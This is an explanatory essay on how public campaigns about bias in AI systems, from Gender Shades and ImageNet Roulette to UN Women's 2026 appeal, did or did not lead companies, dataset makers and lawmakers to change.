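In 2017 several companies sold software that labels the person in a photograph as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three of these products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). Lighter-skinned people made up 80 percent of one existing collection of test faces and 86 percent of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru made their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type.

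The three products labelled 88 to 94 percent of the portraits correctly, but they were wrong about fewer than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men and 21 to 35 percent of darker-skinned women. Random guessing would be wrong half the time. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the portraits and at least 61 percent of each product's errors. All three products also did worst on darker-skinned women when tested on only the South African portraits, which showed people of many skin tones and were about as sharp as the European ones. This is evidence against the possibility that worse photographs from the African parliaments caused the difference.

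The researchers borrowed a practice from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw gives the maker time to fix it before telling the public. In December 2017 they sent all three companies the paper with the company names left out. In February 2018 they published it with the names included, along with a video and a website, and the New York Times covered it. Naming three competitors at once put pressure on each, because a company that did nothing would look worse as soon as another improved.

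IBM released a new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Megvii after 190. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the new versions on the same portraits in August 2018, along with products from two companies that the first study had not named. The table gives the percentage of darker-skinned women each product misclassified.

| Company | Named in the first study | May 2017 | August 2018 |
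|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4 |

After the correction, errors across all the portraits fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points in the three named companies' systems, and accuracy for lighter-skinned men did not decline.

The comparison is weak because nobody had tested Kairos and Amazon in 2017, so we don't know whether they improved too. If Kairos had misclassified 40 percent of darker-skinned women that year, it would have improved by 17.5 points without being named, almost exactly as much as IBM did. The campaign had also reached Kairos, which responded publicly to the first study. In August 2018, IBM's error rate for this group was only about five points lower than Kairos's, so most of the contrast between named and unnamed companies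 comes from Microsoft and Megvii.

There are other reasons to give the campaign credit. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their new versions. Megvii improved the most, although it said less about the study than the other two did, at least in English.

Raji and Buolamwini's follow-up named Amazon in January 2019, and the company then released a new version. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested that version in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities, 20 from each combination of gender and lighter or darker skin. The gap between the groups it labelled most and least accurately was 0.5 points, compared with 31.4 points on the parliamentary portraits in 2018. Celebrities may be easier, because developers often train on their pictures. But Clarifai, a company that no one had publicly audited for this task, had a gap of 19.1 points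 on the same photographs. So a company that researchers had named again had a much smaller gap than one they had not, and Amazon had moved from the large-gap group to the small-gap group after being named. This does not prove that naming Amazon caused the improvement, but the pattern is hard to explain by ordinary product updates alone.

### Repairing the publicized fault

The celebrity photographs also showed a limit to the campaign. Raji and colleagues used the same products to estimate each person's age, counting any estimate within eight years as correct. Microsoft's and Amazon's products, which had nearly closed their gender gaps, were both about 29 percentage points less accurate for darker-skinned women than for the group they did best on.

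Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may encourage companies to fix only the task the audit covered. The figures fit this, but nobody had measured the age gaps before *Gender Shades*, so they may have been even larger then. Age is also harder to judge from a face, and Microsoft's system was right about it only 74 percent of the time overall. Clarifai's system had a smaller age gap of 11 points without a public audit, though it was less accurate for everyone.

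A second limit is that the companies repaired the labelling of strangers as male or female, which is seldom the use of facial software that people fear most. Matching a face to a police photograph is more serious, because a false match can lead to an arrest. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 matching programs and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the program. Raji and colleagues also doubt that better gender labelling helps transgender and non-binary people much, since the software allows only two answers and can harm them whether or not it works as intended.

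A company's own report on how well it has fixed a bias can be misleading. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 percent. The rates differed because IBM counted only answers in which its software had at least 99 percent confidence. A customer who used every answer would have seen an error rate closer to 17 percent.

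Correcting the faults also created a consent problem for people outside the companies. To address the faults, IBM built Diversity in Faces, a collection of pictures that people had uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr. The uploaders had allowed others to reuse the pictures, but neither they nor the people pictured had agreed to the pictures being used in a facial recognition dataset. Sony AI later avoided this problem by paying people for photographs and asking for their consent, but this was expensive, which explains why IBM had not done it.

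### ImageNet Roulette and a removal already under way

ImageNet is a collection of 14 million labelled pictures that many developers have used to train and test image recognition. Its labels come from WordNet, a database of English words, and the full version had 2,832 categories of people. Some were insults, and others, such as "debtor" and "snob", described things that no photograph can show.

In 2019 the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford launched ImageNet Roulette, a website that showed people how ImageNet's categories would label their photographs. In *Everyday people*, Johnson (2019) reported for NBC News that the site tended to describe white people by their jobs and darker-skinned people by their race. It gave Johnson, a reporter, the label "draftsman". The site drew wide attention on 16 September, in connection with an exhibition in Milan. The next day, ImageNet's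 researchers announced that they would remove 600,040 pictures of people, more than half of those in the dataset.

The sequence looked like a quick victory for the artists. Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images after art project*, told it that way in the headline of a report for The Art Newspaper. But the announcement itself, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, gives earlier dates:

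- September 2018: the researchers begin a project on fairness in ImageNet's pictures of people.
- January 2019: they switch off downloads of the full collection.
- August 2019: they submit their paper for review.
- 17 September 2019: they announce the removal.

Crawford and Paglen also write, in their own essay about the project, that the pictures of people began to disappear in January. According to Johnson, ImageNet Roulette had been online for only "a few months" by September, so work on the removal almost certainly started before it launched. The publicity may have affected when the researchers announced their plans, and it certainly affected how many people heard about them. Earlier criticism may also have prompted the removal work, since Yang and colleagues cite *Gender Shades* as evidence of the wider problem.

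Critics also attacked the website as a demonstration. Peter Skomoroch, a former data scientist at LinkedIn, called it "junk science" and accused Paglen and Crawford of building a broken program for shock value. His criticism had some merit, because they had trained their software on categories that most developers never used. The popular version of ImageNet has 1,000 categories, of which only three are people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), so ImageNet Roulette revealed little about commercial products. Its labels were real, however, and ImageNet's own researchers judged 1,593 of the 2,832 person categories to be offensive, either always or in some contexts.

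Yang and colleagues also found a cultural bias that the website's users would probably not have noticed. The pictures in the category "Bahamian" mostly showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Search engines had returned the most distinctive pictures, and the annotators had agreed most readily on those. Deleting insults would not correct this, so the researchers also asked annotators how easily each category brings an image to mind, and set aside the categories that scored low. ImageNet eventually removed 2,702 of the categories from the full collection.

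The removal had little visible effect on the models people built. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) examined 65 models in a popular image recognition library. Only one used the cleaned version from 2021, although 20 of the 65 had been trained since its release. Twenty-four used the 2011 version, which ImageNet no longer offers for download. Crawford co-created ImageNet Roulette and so has an interest in the story, but anyone can check the training data listed for each model in the library. Copies of a dataset remain after it is withdrawn, so someone who wanted to change the models would also have had to persuade their developers.

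### Voice assistants and search answers

In May 2019 UNESCO, the UN agency for education and culture, published *I'd Blush If I Could*, a report on women and digital skills. The title is a reply that Apple's assistant Siri used to give to sexist insults. UNESCO argued that assistants with female voices and submissive answers lead people to expect women to serve others and tolerate abuse. It asked companies to stop making assistants female by default and to program them to discourage insults.

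UNESCO's report acknowledges that Apple had already changed Siri's reply to the insult by April 2019, to "I don't know how to respond to that". Journalists had been testing how assistants responded to harassment since at least 2017, so earlier publicity is a more likely cause of the change than the report. The change was also small, since Siri still did not object to the insult.

In 2021, two years after UNESCO had asked for the change, Apple began asking new users of Siri in English to choose a voice. American users had previously got a female voice unless they changed it. Apple attributed the change to its own commitment to diversity. UNESCO may have contributed to general pressure on Apple, but its share cannot be separated from that of the journalists, Apple staff and others who had complained about the same thing.

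The Correct the Internet campaign began in New Zealand in 2023 after its organizers noticed that search engines often answered questions about sporting records with men's names even when a woman held the record. For example, when asked who had scored the most goals in international football, a search engine might name Cristiano Ronaldo, although the Canadian Christine Sinclair had scored 190, far more than he had. That answer reflected an unstated assumption that "football" means men's football. The campaign's website listed wrong answers like this one and helped people report them through the search engines' feedback forms.

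This design gives people a way to act on the problem they learn about, which awareness campaigns often fail to do. Anyone can check the result by asking the question again, but it is harder to know why an answer changed. A search company might have responded to 1,000 reports, or its software might have picked up the correct answer from news stories about the campaign. Either way, the campaign corrects one answer at a time. A search engine that now names Sinclair may still give a man's name for the most caps or the most World Cup goals, unless someone at the company treats the reports as evidence of a general fault.

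### UN Women's call in 2026

UN Women, the UN agency for gender equality, called on governments, companies and developers to include the rights and experiences of women and girls at every stage of AI, from development to governance. It made the call in June 2026, shortly before two international meetings on AI in Geneva. Its *AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people* notes that only 24 of 138 countries mentioned gender in a national AI strategy, and that only 51 percent of marketers have people test AI-generated advertising material before they release it. UN News (2026) carried the message to a wider audience.

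The appeal reports that 44 percent of 133 AI systems showed gender bias and 26 percent showed both gender and racial bias. Global Government Forum's *UN Women urges governments and developers to embed gender equality into AI* (2026) traces these figures to a centre at the Haas business school in Berkeley. Two of the centre's researchers, Genevieve Smith and Ishita Rustagi, presented them in a 2021 article and described the 133 as biased systems, which the centre had collected from public reports. The 44 percent is therefore the share of known biased systems that showed gender bias. It doesn't measure how common gender bias is among AI systems in general, and it includes no cases from the past five years.

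Overstating what a number shows may help a campaign at first, but it gives sceptical developers an easy reason to dismiss the campaign's other arguments. That would be a pity here, because the count of national strategies is a better one and doesn't depend on how anyone defines bias.

In June the Unstereotype Alliance (2026), an advertising industry group that UN Women convenes, published a framework for marketers who use AI, but reserved the full guidance for its members. In September UN Women launched a Digital, Innovation and AI Hub to bring together governments, technology companies and women's groups, according to Down To Earth's *UN Women launches AI hub to put gender equality at centre* (2026). These new efforts aim to persuade people, and are not evidence that anyone has changed an AI system. A fair test would be to recount the national strategies that mention gender in a few years.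 A rise from 24 to 60, for example, would show that more governments had written about gender, but someone would still have to check whether they had acted on it.

### Training staff and noticing bias

Employers often use unconscious bias training to raise awareness among their staff. The largest body of evidence on the methods behind this training comes from *A meta-analysis of procedures to change implicit measures*, a 2019 review by Patrick Forscher and colleagues that combined 492 studies with more than 87,000 participants in total. The studies tried to change people's scores on tests of automatic associations by various methods, such as showing them examples that contradict a stereotype.

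The procedures changed the scores somewhat but had very little effect on behaviour. If automatic associations drive people's choices, reducing them should make the choices fairer. Forscher and colleagues also checked whether changes in the scores accounted for changes in behaviour, and found no such link. This fits the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues, in which participants' scores on an association test did not predict whom they chose.

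Most of the 492 studies used a single short session and measured the effect soon afterwards, so they can't rule out that a longer course would do better. A workplace experiment was not much more encouraging. In *The mixed effects of online diversity training*, Edward Chang, Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 3,000 employees of a large international company to a one-hour online diversity course or a comparison course. The diversity course improved some attitudes, particularly among employees who had initially been less supportive of women, but changed little of what people did at work. These findings are a reason to doubt that a lecture on bias will make recruiters reject a biased ranking, although neither study concerned AI or tested how people respond to rankings.

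Recruiters would also have to notice the bias first. *Racial bias in AI training data: Do laypersons notice?* (2025), by researchers at Penn State and Oregon State universities, reports three experiments with 769 participants, who saw examples of the faces that had supposedly trained a program to recognize emotions. In one version, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black, so the program could easily learn to associate race with emotion. Most participants did not notice anything wrong. Black participants were more likely to notice, especially when the pictures linked Black people with the negative emotion. Participants were better at detecting bias when they saw the program perform badly for one race.

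That last finding suggests that staff should look at a tool's results instead of its training data, which they can seldom see anyway. But results usually arrive a few at a time, and Wilson's participants also saw too few to detect a moderate bias. If a tool recommends men 60 percent of the time when it should recommend men and women equally, a recruiter who sees ten recommendations will see about six men on average. A fair tool would also recommend six or more men in about 38 percent of batches of ten, so seeing six men would not give even a well-trained recruiter a good reason to object. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) adds that AI makes bias harder to detect by presenting its output as objective, which may discourage the recruiter from looking at all.

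People who notice bias in a system may have no power to correct it. Raji and colleagues mention transgender Uber drivers who could not start work because facial analysis software had locked them out of their accounts. The drivers did not need a campaign to tell them about the fault, but only Uber or its supplier could correct it.

### From publicity to audits and laws

Campaigners can argue that awareness was only meant to be part of the solution, and that publicity brings in other people who can test a system, regulate it or refuse to buy it. The history of *Gender Shades* provides considerable evidence for this. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, traces many later audits of image software back to it. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) draws on the same line of research to test recent image generators from Google and OpenAI for gender and skin-tone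 bias. Amazon shareholders who wanted the company to stop selling facial recognition to police cited *Gender Shades*, and so did Kamala Harris, then a senator, in letters to federal agencies.

In June 2020, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. These decisions went much further than reducing error rates. *Gender Shades* was only partly responsible for them, since they came during nationwide protests over racism and policing, and civil rights groups had organized the local campaigns behind the city bans. The study provided figures that the protesters and civil rights groups could use.

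Laws based on an awareness campaign's test can miss biases that the test doesn't measure. Raji and colleagues report that several proposed US laws would have used tests like *Gender Shades* to decide whether facial software was fit for use. Under a rule that checked only gender labelling, Microsoft and Amazon would have passed in October 2019 despite their 29-point gaps in age estimation. Raji and colleagues want auditors to examine both how a company builds and tests its software and how the software scores. They take the idea from tax enforcement in Australia and Malaysia, where companies paid more of what they owed after auditors began checking their internal procedures as well as the documents they submitted.
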